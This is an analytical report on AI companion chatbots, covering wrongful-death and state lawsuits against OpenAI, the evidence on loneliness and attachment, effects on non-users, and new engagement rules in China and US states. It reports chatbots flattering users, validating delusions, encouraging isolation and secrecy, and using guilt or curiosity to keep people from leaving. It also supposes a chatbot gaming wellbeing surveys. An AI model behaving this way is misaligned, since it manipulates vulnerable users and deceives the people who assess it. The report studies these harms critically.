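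| Florida and eight other states against OpenAI | OpenAI made false claims about safety | No rulings by 25 October |

By 25 October 2026, no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or injury, according to Moen. The Soelberg ruling was procedural. The judge rejected OpenAI's argument that the federal case should end because the family was also suing in a state court, The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports.

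The states' suits may be easier to win because they rely mainly on consumer-protection law. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the main charge in the eight suits filed in October is that OpenAI claimed harmful products were safe. A state could probably prove this without showing that ChatGPT caused any particular death. The states also cite sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI tried to increase engagement and build dependency.

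### Causes and numbers

Lawsuits can reveal evidence that researchers rarely see, such as the full record of someone's last months of conversations with a chatbot. These logs can show whether the chatbot agreed with a delusion, discouraged the person from confiding in their family or urged them to get help, and in what order. They can therefore make it plausible that the chatbot's design led to harm. But complaints quote the passages that help the plaintiff, and the rest may stay private if the case settles.

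Even with a complete log, no one can tell what the person would have done without the chatbot. Someone in despair may talk about suicide to a chatbot because it is always available. The chatbot may have made things worse, made no difference or delayed a death that happened anyway.

Nobody can work out the size of the risk by counting lawsuits. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, and worldwide about 9 people in every 100,000 die by suicide each year. If its users died by suicide at that rate, about 90,000 would do so each year even if ChatGPT had no effect. Thirty-three suits are a tiny number by comparison, but most bereaved families never sue, and many may not know what their relative was typing. If ChatGPT raised or lowered the suicide rate among its users by 1%, it would cause or prevent about 900 deaths a year. The lawsuits and the grateful forum posts would probably look much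 the same in either case.

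## From effects on individuals to harm to society

The lawsuits concern harm to particular people and their families. Society could also suffer if harms that are small or rare for each user add up across many users, or if people who have never used a companion app lose something when others do. Researchers have measured some of the effects on users but have hardly studied the people around them. Ruan and colleagues reviewed some of the best-known research and found few studies of how AI affects social relationships.

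### Small losses among many people

In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, two weeks without AI reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations. Most people would barely notice a change of that size in themselves, but it could matter in a large population. If loneliness scores follow a bell curve and 20 in every 100 people score above a cutoff for being lonely, raising everyone's score by 0.10 standard deviations would put about 23 in 100 above it. If a quarter of American adults used AI as the trial's participants did, and using it raised loneliness by as much as giving it up reduced it, about 2 million more of them would be lonely.

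Those are big assumptions, and the trial's estimate is also imprecise. The margin of error implied by its published p-value would put the total between about 200,000 and nearly 4 million. A small effect matters more in a large population, but the estimate of it is no more certain. Small benefits also add up, so if companions make a bad hour easier for millions of people, the total benefit is large.

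The participants' comments suggest what people might be losing. About 42% described better social interactions during the two weeks, another 42% little or no change, and 9% worse or mixed interactions. In 8% of the comments, people said they had turned to others for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI. If a man asks ChatGPT for a recipe instead of ringing his aunt, she loses the conversation too. But a colleague who has already explained the same spreadsheet to him twice may be glad that he now asks ChatGPT.

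### Severe cases among a billion users

In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company estimated that 0.15% of users in a given week show "potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment" to ChatGPT. It was looking for signs such as an exclusive attachment that comes at the expense of the user's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026) gives the company 1.2 billion weekly users. ChatGPT alone had reached that number by early November, according to the research firm Sacra. The calculation is:

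0.0015 × 1,200,000,000 = 1,800,000 people a week

| Possible sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users, October 2025 | Applied to 1.2 billion users |
|---|---|---|
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.8 million |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.8 million |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 840,000 |

If the 2025 rates still hold, OpenAI's methods would pick out this many people each week. Adding the rows together would double-count users who show more than one sign. The figures also do not show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress.

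Many of these people may not be unusually attached. OpenAI says it has to tolerate some false positives to find enough of the real cases, as with medical tests for rare diseases. Suppose 500 in every million users are heavily attached, and a detector finds 400 of them but also wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the other users. It would flag about 1,400 people per million, or 0.14%, close to OpenAI's figure. Fewer than a third of those flagged would be heavily attached, and the detector would miss another 100 people who were.

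We also can't tell from the weekly figure how many people are affected over a year, because OpenAI's announcement doesn't include how long signs of attachment last. The annual total could be anywhere from 1.8 million, if the same people show these signs every week, to almost 94 million, if different people do so each week.

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025, so the same percentage then meant 1.2 million people. The rate itself may have changed. OpenAI has since retired GPT-4o, the model many users were most attached to, and it estimated in the 2025 announcement that an update had cut undesirable replies about emotional reliance by about 80%. But the figures leave out apps such as Replika, where attachment is presumably much more common.

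If one in 100 of the 1.8 million were seriously harmed, that would be 18,000 people, enough to matter to health services and to many families. Yet a random survey of 5,000 ChatGPT users would probably include none of them.

### Friends who are less available

When someone stays in with an AI companion, a friend may lose an evening with them. Zhao and colleagues found that people saw others in person more often when they had no access to AI, which suggests that those others had been seeing less of them before. But the researchers questioned only the participants, not the friends and relatives who might have noticed a difference. *Living with AI Companions* also linked heavier use to less time with people, though it could not establish which came first.

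In interviews with Pang and colleagues, one person said that "AI outperforms real friends" because there is no need to consider its preferences or make a social effort. Three of the 30 interviewees tended to avoid social interaction. Another interviewee felt that seeing a human partner at the same time would be disrespectful to the AI, but would end the AI relationship if someone suitable came along.

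Even enthusiasts rarely report that AI has replaced human relationships. Pataranutaporn and colleagues found that 1.1% of the top posts on the "My Boyfriend is AI" forum described this, while 4.1% came from people whose human partners knew about the AI. Replacement could be much more common than these posts suggest, because people writing about something else need not mention a friend they have neglected.

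The idea that AI companions will leave non-users short of friends is still conjecture. If users withdraw from social life, they could affect more people than just themselves. A five-a-side football match needs ten players, so if three of a group's 12 regulars stay at home, the other nine lose their game too. But companion users are lonelier than average, and when someone who rarely saw anyone withdraws, fewer people lose company. Using a companion also sometimes gives people the confidence to make new friends.

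### Changed expectations of other people

Non-users could also suffer if companion users become less patient with them. The evidence so far comes from users. In the three-week American trial, people who had talked to a sycophantic chatbot were slightly less satisfied with human contact. One of the people Pang and colleagues interviewed admitted using AI as a substitute when friends were unsatisfying. Chen and Hiniker suggest that people who get used to a relationship centred on their own needs may find the demands of human relationships increasingly burdensome.

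For this to harm anyone else, users would have to act on their dissatisfaction, perhaps by cutting a phone call short or not asking how a friend's operation went. Teixeira, Shergill and Laban (2026), in *Human–AI interactions reshape the self and our social networks*, go further and argue that habits people form with chatbots spread to others, because people adapt to one another when they talk. If so, someone who has never used a chatbot could pick up these habits from a flatmate. This is plausible, since people copy each other's manners, but they could also copy good habits that a user might learn from a chatbot, such as asking what happened before giving advice.

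Researchers could test whether chatbots harm non-users by following pairs of friends and giving a chatbot to only one friend in each pair. If the other friend began to feel less understood, that would be much stronger evidence of harm than anything available now.

### Less pressure to deal with the causes of loneliness

Bloom fears that companions will relieve the discomfort that pushes lonely people to change their lives. Companions could also reduce political pressure. If a council closes a day centre and the people who used it have chatbots to talk to, fewer of them may complain, and the council may find it easier to leave the centre closed. Critics of food banks similarly worry that feeding people tonight makes it easier for governments to leave benefits too low.

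*Chatbots can't hug* (Alvaro, 2026) reports on research led by Monash University that criticises companies for marketing AI companions as a solution to loneliness. More than 40% of young Australians say they feel lonely, and one in seven has been persistently lonely for over two years. A government that accepted the marketing might spend less on youth clubs, but there is no evidence yet that any government has done so. Chatbots also may not make much difference to this spending. As Turkle says, governments cut programmes that paid for care before these products existed, so complaints from lonely people can't have put much pressure on them.

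### Could companions become a collective trap?

People can be worse off for having a product they choose to use if it makes life worse for people who don't use it, though economists usually assume otherwise. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, tested this with more than 1,000 American college students. They asked users of TikTok and Instagram how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. The students could receive real money, so they had a reason to answer honestly.

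| Average value that users put on four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| They deactivate while everyone else stays | Want $55 | Want $47 |
| They deactivate when the other participating students have been asked to as well | Want $39 | Want $37 |
| All participating students deactivate together, including them | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |
| Share of users who would pay for everyone to deactivate | 60% | 46% |

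The results look contradictory, because the same students wanted $55 to give up TikTok and would have paid $24 to be rid of it. The explanation lies in what each question compares:

Gain from using the product = value to a user − value to a non-user

Gain from the product's existence = value to a user − value if nobody has it

If a world without TikTok is worth $0 to students, using TikTok is worth −$24 on average. Using it is worth $55 more than being left out, so not using it while others do is worth −$79. Each student is right to stay on TikTok, but most would prefer it not to exist. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a "product market trap", and it can occur even if no one is addicted or mistaken.

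*Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) reports that the students most often said they stayed because they feared missing out. In a similar experiment, users of map apps wanted those apps to exist, so a general dislike of technology doesn't explain the result. However, only about half of those who began the surveys chose to take part in the deactivation study. The joint deactivation would also go ahead only if two-thirds of the students at a university signed up, and the Instagram users put the chance of that at about 45%.

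AI can create the same kind of trap when people compete. In *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025) asked parents what they would pay for a three-month AI subscription for their teenager's education. Their offers rose by more than 60% as the share of other teenagers using AI went from 20% to 80%. Yet 44% of parents said they would prefer a world in which no students were allowed to use AI. Parents who had also read that AI might weaken quantitative reasoning were willing to pay about as much as the others, even though 57% of them preferred that world.

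Private chats with a companion lack the features that create these traps. If a neighbour talks to Replika every evening, you don't miss any jokes or party invitations, and your children don't fall behind theirs at school. People therefore have little reason to get a companion for fear of missing out.

A trap could still form if companions made friends less available. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a woman values an evening with friends at 5, an evening with a companion at 3 and an evening alone at 1. While her friends are free, she sees them. If enough of them start staying in with their companions, she has to choose between a companion and being alone, so she gets a companion too. She is then 2 better off than she would be alone, but 2 worse off than when nobody had a companion.

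This trap would be harder to fall into than TikTok's and easier to escape. If all her friends had the same preferences, none of them would stay in to begin with, so the trap forms only if some of them are shy, tired or acting on impulse. Five friends can arrange to meet again with a few messages, whereas no student can persuade a whole campus to leave TikTok. Nobody seems to have asked companion users what they would pay for everyone, including themselves, to lose access, so for companions the collective trap is still only a possibility.

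### Do companions widen social inequality?

Companions can also make a society more unequal if they help people who already have friends more than people who have none. *How AI companions could deepen social inequality* (Zhang Qiyang, Zhang Renwen and Liu Nan, Nature Human Behaviour, September 2026) makes this argument, which SmarterArticles' *The Loneliness Divide* (2026) describes. People with strong social ties tend to use companions as a supplement, for example to rehearse a difficult conversation. Isolated people are more likely to use them as a substitute, and may gradually lose social skills through lack of practice, which the paper calls "social deskilling".

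The paper uses a model from safety science in which harm occurs when gaps in several layers of protection line up. For example, a lonely student might have no friend who notices that he has stopped going out, while his companion app has no crisis procedure and the regulator treats it like any other app. The paper calls weak regulation the most urgent gap.

The framework draws on existing studies and includes no new trial. Those studies strongly support the claim that isolated people rely on AI companions more. In Maples and colleagues' survey of Replika users, 90% of the students were lonely. Character.AI users with smaller social networks were more likely to name companionship as their main reason for using chatbots. In Folk and Dunn's year-long study, people who felt disconnected went on to use chatbots more.

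The evidence that isolated people fare worse is much weaker. The surveys in Guangzhou and Japan and the trial of the therapy chatbot Kai found the most favourable results among people who were lonely or had weak ties. These studies covered different products, and a chatbot backed by clinicians may help people that an ordinary companion wouldn't. But they show that isolated users don't always fare worse.

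Inequality can also grow without anyone being harmed. Suppose a sociable student rehearses with an AI companion and makes three new friends, while an isolated student spends a pleasant hour with one each evening. Both are better off, but the gap between them is wider. Someone who cares mainly about the worst-off would welcome this, but someone who cares about the gap might not.

Uğuz (2026), in *Are AI Companions Creating A Novel Form of Discrimination?*, objects to the business model of AI companions. Bereaved, isolated or mentally ill people are more likely to form intense attachments, so companies that depend on engagement may profit most from the least resilient users. This fits Replika's own finding that its heavy users tended to be struggling. "Discrimination" seems the wrong word if a company treats everyone alike and vulnerable people respond more strongly. But the incentive would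 be just as worrying under another name, because the company would lose some of its best customers if they recovered and left.

### Earlier alarms

People have worried before that a new technology would cause loneliness. In 1998 the psychologist Robert Kraut and colleagues reported small increases in loneliness and depression among new internet users, a result known as the "Internet Paradox". When they followed up the same households, most of the harm had disappeared, as SmarterArticles recounts. Sceptics can reasonably expect some current findings to fade too, since many come from short trials of products that people are still learning to use.

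The comparison is only partly comforting. Kraut and colleagues reported in 2002 that, in a second, larger sample, internet use predicted better outcomes for extraverts and people with plenty of support, but worse outcomes for introverts and people with little support. The Singapore paper makes a similar prediction about companions. The internet also became more useful for friendship as more people's friends went online, but a companion app doesn't bring its user closer to other people when they download it too. Kraut worked on both the two-week trial without AI and *Living with AI Companions*, so he evidently thinks the question is worth asking again.

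### What national figures can reveal

Americans were spending less time together long before they had chatbots. AI Frontiers' *A Glimpse into the Future of AI Companions* cites a University of Rochester study which found that, between 2003 and 2020, the average time an American spent alone rose from 4.75 to 5.5 hours a day, while time with friends fell from an hour to 20 minutes. The 2020 figures exaggerate the change because the pandemic began that year. But ChatGPT did not appear until late 2022, so chatbots cannot have started the decline. They could still add to the decline or make it easier to bear.

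The best-known figures on loneliness don't help distinguish between these possibilities. Khazanah Research Institute's *AI Companionship I* reports a World Health Organization estimate that loneliness affects one in six people worldwide, but a single figure can't show whether loneliness has changed. Trends since 2022 are hard to interpret because chatbots spread just as social life was recovering from the pandemic. Loneliness could fall even if AI did some harm, and it could rise for many other reasons. Partnership rates would respond even more slowly, since most of today's couples met before companion apps were common.

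The likely effects are also too small to show up in national figures. Pew found that 4% of American adults use chatbots for companionship. If this made each of them lonelier by 0.2 standard deviations, twice the effect that Zhao and colleagues found, the share of all adults above the cutoff in the earlier example would rise from 20% to about 20.2%. A survey of 5,000 people has a margin of error of about one percentage point, so it could not detect this change or a benefit of the same size.

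Comparing groups with different access to companions is more promising than looking at the national loneliness rate. When Character.AI ended open-ended chat for minors in November 2025, its 17-year-old users lost access to it while its 18-year-old users kept it. Researchers could have learned from this change by surveying both groups and their friends before and after it.

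## Laws and product changes aimed at engagement

If companies harm users by pursuing engagement, users should benefit when companies stop. Governments and companies have begun to make changes that could test this. Most restrict particular features or replies but leave the business model alone. If users are no better off afterward, the incentive to pursue engagement could still be causing harm, because a company that loses one way of keeping people talking can look for another.

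### China's rules on emotional interaction

China's internet regulator published draft rules in December 2025 amid concern about addiction to AI companions, according to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* It issued the final version with four other agencies on 10 April 2026, and the rules took effect on 15 July. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) summarises them in English, and the law firm City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026) translates them in full into Japanese.

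The rules cover services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication to provide continuing emotional interaction. Work assistants and question-answering services are exempt unless they provide such interaction, so it is unclear how the rules treat a general-purpose chatbot that some people confide in. Four articles deal with engagement:

- Article 8 forbids providers to pander to users excessively, induce emotional dependence or addiction and damage users' real relationships.
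- Article 10 forbids them to make replacing social contact, controlling users' psychology or inducing dependence a goal of the service.
- Article 18 requires a reminder about time after every two hours of continuous use, and a prominent notice that the content is AI-generated if a user shows signs of excessive dependence.
- Article 19 requires them to stop promptly when a user asks to leave, and not to obstruct the user by continuing the conversation.

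A regulator could check compliance with Article 19 by saying goodbye to an app a few hundred times, as De Freitas and his co-authors did. Article 8 would be much harder to enforce. City-Yuwa's translation links pandering, dependence and damaged relationships in a way that suggests a regulator must prove all three, which researchers have struggled to do even with randomised trials. Article 10 has a different weakness, because a company that aims for 30-day retention can truthfully say that it never aimed for addiction.

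Fines start at 10,000 yuan and reach 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) if a breach harms someone's life or health. These fines are small for a large company, but regulators can also order it to stop providing the service. Providers must file a safety assessment before launch and again when they reach a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The assessment must cover how long people use the service, which could be valuable to researchers, but the rules do not require anyone to publish it.

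Dong and Wang (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticise the rules for unclear definitions and for using a single criterion to identify vulnerable users. They would consider users' mental condition as well as age. Age alone would miss many of the people Replika found among its heaviest users, such as adults going through a divorce or a serious illness.

### American state laws

California passed the first detailed American law on AI companions, SB 243, in October 2025. According to analyses by the California Senate Judiciary Committee and the California Assembly, an early version would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates". Technology trade associations opposed the bill. The final text, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), omits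 that clause and the earlier requirement for regular outside audits. Companies must have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, tell users that the chatbot is artificial if they might otherwise be misled, and remind users they know to be minors every three hours to take a break.

Washington and Oregon went further in March 2026. Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) requires "reasonable measures" against manipulative engagement techniques used on minors, and lists eight:

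- prompting the user to come back for emotional support
- excessive praise designed to build attachment or prolong use
- imitating a romantic relationship
- acting distressed, lonely or abandoned when the user wants to leave
- encouraging isolation from family or friends, or exclusive reliance on the chatbot
- encouraging secrecy towards parents
- discouraging breaks
- asking for gifts or purchases as though the relationship depended on them

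The Oregon Legislature's *Enrolled Senate Bill 1546* has a shorter list, which includes rewards or affirmations given "with the purpose of reinforcing behavior or maximizing the time" a minor spends with the companion. According to Gluck's *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (2026), the bill also covers replies that try to make a minor who is leaving feel guilty or sorry for the chatbot.

| Rules | In force | Whom the engagement rules protect | Reminders about time or breaks | Main sanction |
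|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | July 2026 | All users | Every 2 hours, all users | Fines up to 200,000 yuan; order to stop the service |
| California | January 2026 | No engagement rules | Every 3 hours, known minors | Users can sue for $1,000 per violation, or their actual losses if higher |
| Oregon | January 2027 | Minors | Every 3 hours, minors | As in California |
| Washington | January 2027 | Minors | None | Action under consumer-protection law |

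(Washington also requires regular notices that the chatbot is not human, every hour for minors and every three hours for adults, as Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* explains.)

### How a breach could be proved

Some of these clauses depend on what the chatbot writes and others on what the company intended. A parent could show with screenshots that a companion told a 15-year-old it would be lonely without her. To prove that a points system exists "with the purpose of" maximising time spent, a lawyer would probably need internal documents, such as A/B test results or a memo setting a usage target. Outside auditors, unlike courts, can't order companies to hand these over.

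Even the screenshot might not prove a violation. Companies have to take reasonable measures, not guarantee every reply, so one bad message from a model that writes millions a day proves little. A high rate of such messages across hundreds of test conversations would be better evidence. The company must also know that the user is a minor, though in Oregon it is enough to have reason to believe so, and in Washington knowledge isn't required if the product is aimed at minors. The Reason Foundation, a think tank that generally opposes regulation, complains in *Washington’s companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026) that such wording makes compliance "a guessing game" and asks for objective requirements tied to concrete product features. Limits on login rewards or exit screens would meet that standard better than a ban on "excessive" praise.

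The goodbye clauses also do not cover the curiosity hook, the tactic that worked best in De Freitas's experiment. The chatbot hints that it has one more thing to say, which expresses no distress and need not make the user feel guilty. Washington's clause on discouraging breaks might cover this tactic, and China's Article 19 seems to. Under Oregon's goodbye clause, a company could probably replace guilt trips with curiosity hooks and keep users for longer than before.

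Users will rarely see break reminders. Claypool estimates that people spend up to 93 minutes a day on Character.AI, and someone who did so in one sitting would not reach even China's two-hour threshold for a reminder. XiaoIce's 29-hour conversation would have triggered 14 reminders in China and nine for a minor in California. But a teenager who opens an app 12 times a day for 20 minutes at a time might see none. Gluck points out that California's law does not define how long a pause must be to restart the count.

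### Virginia's proposals and the federal inquiry

By the end of July 2026, 16 states had passed chatbot laws, according to JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study by the commission that advises Virginia's legislature on technology. Virginia had considered two bills but sent them to the commission for study. JCOTS recommends new legislation based on six principles:

1. Mitigate extreme harms for all users.
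2. Regulate design features instead of content.
3. Require transparency and accountability.
4. Let users choose, with cautious settings as the default.
5. Review what the law achieves.
6. Involve the people it affects.

The options under these principles apply to all chatbots, because people use general-purpose ones as companions too. They include break reminders every two hours, a summary of use after each session, and a way to end a conversation that is no harder than continuing it. By default, a chatbot would flatter users less, avoid presenting itself as human-like and refuse romantic conversations. Adults could create an account and opt out of these defaults.

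This is closer to what researchers have varied in trials than any of the state laws above are. JCOTS also suggests exempting chatbots that can't remember a user between conversations, which fits the evidence less well. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, memory made no difference to people's emotional or social health. JCOTS accepts that there is little evidence of design features causing harm across the population, but argues that the severe cases justify acting anyway. It adds that Virginia has no agency with the technical expertise to enforce such a law.

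Congress had passed no chatbot law when the study appeared, though the House of Representatives had approved a bill requiring chatbots to remind minors to take a break after three hours of use. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, opened an inquiry into AI companions. It ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to report what they had done to evaluate safety, limit harm to children and warn users and parents. JCOTS, writing 11 months later, reports no findings from the inquiry.

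Regulators may be able to address some emotional tactics without new laws. In the Harvard Gazette's *Got emotional wellness app?*, De Freitas suggests that the FTC could treat some of these tactics as deceptive, and that the European Union's AI Act already covers manipulative techniques that exploit vulnerable people. He would also require companies to show that the benefits of human-like features outweigh the risks.

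### Changes by companies

Character.AI made the biggest change when it ended open-ended chat for minors after the lawsuits. It runs a separate, more conservative model for the features minors can still use. OpenAI now estimates users' ages from their behaviour and gives those it thinks are under 18 a restricted version of ChatGPT. Google has blocked its chatbot from simulating intimacy or expressing personal needs to minors. Meta, whose chief executive had rejected parental controls, has since announced settings that let parents turn off its AI characters.

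According to JCOTS, Common Sense Media still rates all of these companies' chatbots "high risk" or "unacceptable risk." Parents, or people speaking for them, also told the commission's researchers that some of the controls don't work well. Parental controls also don't help lonely adults.

Testing before release could protect adults too. OpenAI announced in October 2025 that it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models. Such a test can stop a company from releasing another model as sycophantic as the GPT-4o update. But it grades the model's replies, so a model could pass and its users could still become dependent over months of ordinary conversations with acceptable replies.

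To avoid upsetting attached users, De Freitas suggests releasing updates first to people who are less invested in the app, such as those on the free version. This would protect heavy users from a botched update, but not from one that is painful only to people who have spent a year with the old personality.

### Products and measures with another aim

The wellbeing app Flourish used no manipulative goodbyes in the audit, which shows that a company can build a companion without them. The best evidence on whether such apps make people better off is the six-week student trial in De Freitas's review. The trial probably tested Flourish, though the review describes the product only as a wellness-oriented companion. Students given the app became less lonely and had better emotional and general wellbeing than students without it. But the trial did not compare the app with a companion trained for engagement,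 so it did not test the diagnosis.

In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, De Freitas proposes that designers keep the features that make people feel secure, such as constant availability, validation and empathy, and remove simulated distress, guilt appeals and abrupt updates. Keeping validation is questionable because, in the three-week American trial, a chatbot that always took the user's side left people less satisfied with their human contact.

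Changing how a product's success is measured would go deeper than changing its features. Ruan and colleagues propose assessing products on physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary wellbeing, using both surveys and records of behaviour. Their "return on flourishing" measure includes safeguards to stop a gain on one dimension from hiding a serious loss on another, so a companion that made people calmer but caused them to lose their friends would fail.

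Companies could also game a wellbeing score, most simply by choosing when to survey users. The relief from a chat can wear off by the next day, so a company that surveyed users only after sessions could report a large benefit every day without making anyone less lonely for long.

The average life-satisfaction score can also rise because unhappy users leave. Suppose 80 users rate their lives at 7 out of 10 and 20 rate theirs at 3, for an average of 6.2. If the 20 delete the app in despair, the average rises to 7.0, though nobody is better off. A company could also raise the average by turning away people with depression. And a chatbot trained to raise the score might learn to remind users, shortly before the survey, how well they are doing.

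The remedy, though slow and expensive, is to randomly assign users to versions of the product and have someone independent question all of them months later, including those who have quit.

### Objections

Adults may reasonably ask why a government should decide how affectionate their chatbot is. The American engagement rules avoid this objection by protecting only minors, whereas China's apply to everyone. Virginia's proposal is a compromise that lets adults have a flirtatious companion if they ask for one. IAPP's *A view from DC* says that bills of this kind "seek to regulate loneliness".

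People who have no one else have the most to lose from restrictions on companion chatbots. If a teenager confides in a chatbot because he trusts nobody around him, he still has no one to confide in after a company cuts him off. China's rules forbid virtual partners and relatives for minors but encourage providers to develop companionship products for the elderly, so the government evidently sees some value in them.

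In the United States, companies may argue that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's words as speech, and that users have a right to receive them. Washington's and Oregon's limits on what a chatbot may express seem more vulnerable to this challenge than rules about timers, points or exit buttons. Washington's law, unlike Oregon's, includes a provision that keeps the rest of the law in force if a court strikes down one clause.

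Users might also move to less careful apps. App stores offer hundreds of alternatives, and Latham & Watkins thinks China's rules are unlikely to apply to providers based abroad. A teenager who left a companion app for an obscure one with no age check might be worse off, but a move to ChatGPT could give them better protection in an emergency. JCOTS describes a test of 25 chatbots in which researchers simulated teenagers in a health crisis. General-purpose chatbots responded appropriately more than 80% of the time, and companion chatbots only 22%. Nobody seems to have tracked where Character.AI's younger users went.

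### Which measures have been tested

| Measure | Evidence about users |
|---|---|
| Less flattery and agreement | Three-week randomised trial: slightly more satisfaction with human contact |
| Less relationship-seeking behaviour | Four-week randomised trial: weaker attachment, no measurable change in emotional or social health |
| Neutral replies to goodbyes | Experiments: people leave sooner; wellbeing not measured |
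| Notices that the chatbot is an AI | Short experiments: lower ratings for empathy in some, but no protection against sycophantic advice |
| Break reminders | No published results on wellbeing |
| No open-ended chat for minors | No published results on wellbeing |

Lawmakers have relied most on notices and break reminders, the measures with the least evidence behind them. These are cheap, easy to check and unlikely to offend anyone, which may explain their popularity. There is better evidence for reducing flattery, but none of the four laws in the earlier table sets a measurable limit on flattery.

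The new laws alone will fill few of these gaps. California's annual reports, which begin in July 2027, will include the number of referrals to crisis services but not measures of time spent, dependence or loneliness. A rise in referrals could mean that more users are in distress or that the software has become better at detecting it. One bill before Congress would order a four-year study of chatbots and minors' mental health, but would also block states from passing laws on the same matters.

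Chai, for example, could test the diagnosis more directly by repeating its 30-day experiment with one chatbot trained for engagement and another trained for users' wellbeing. Six months later, it could ask both groups of users about their sleep, their friends and how lonely they feel.
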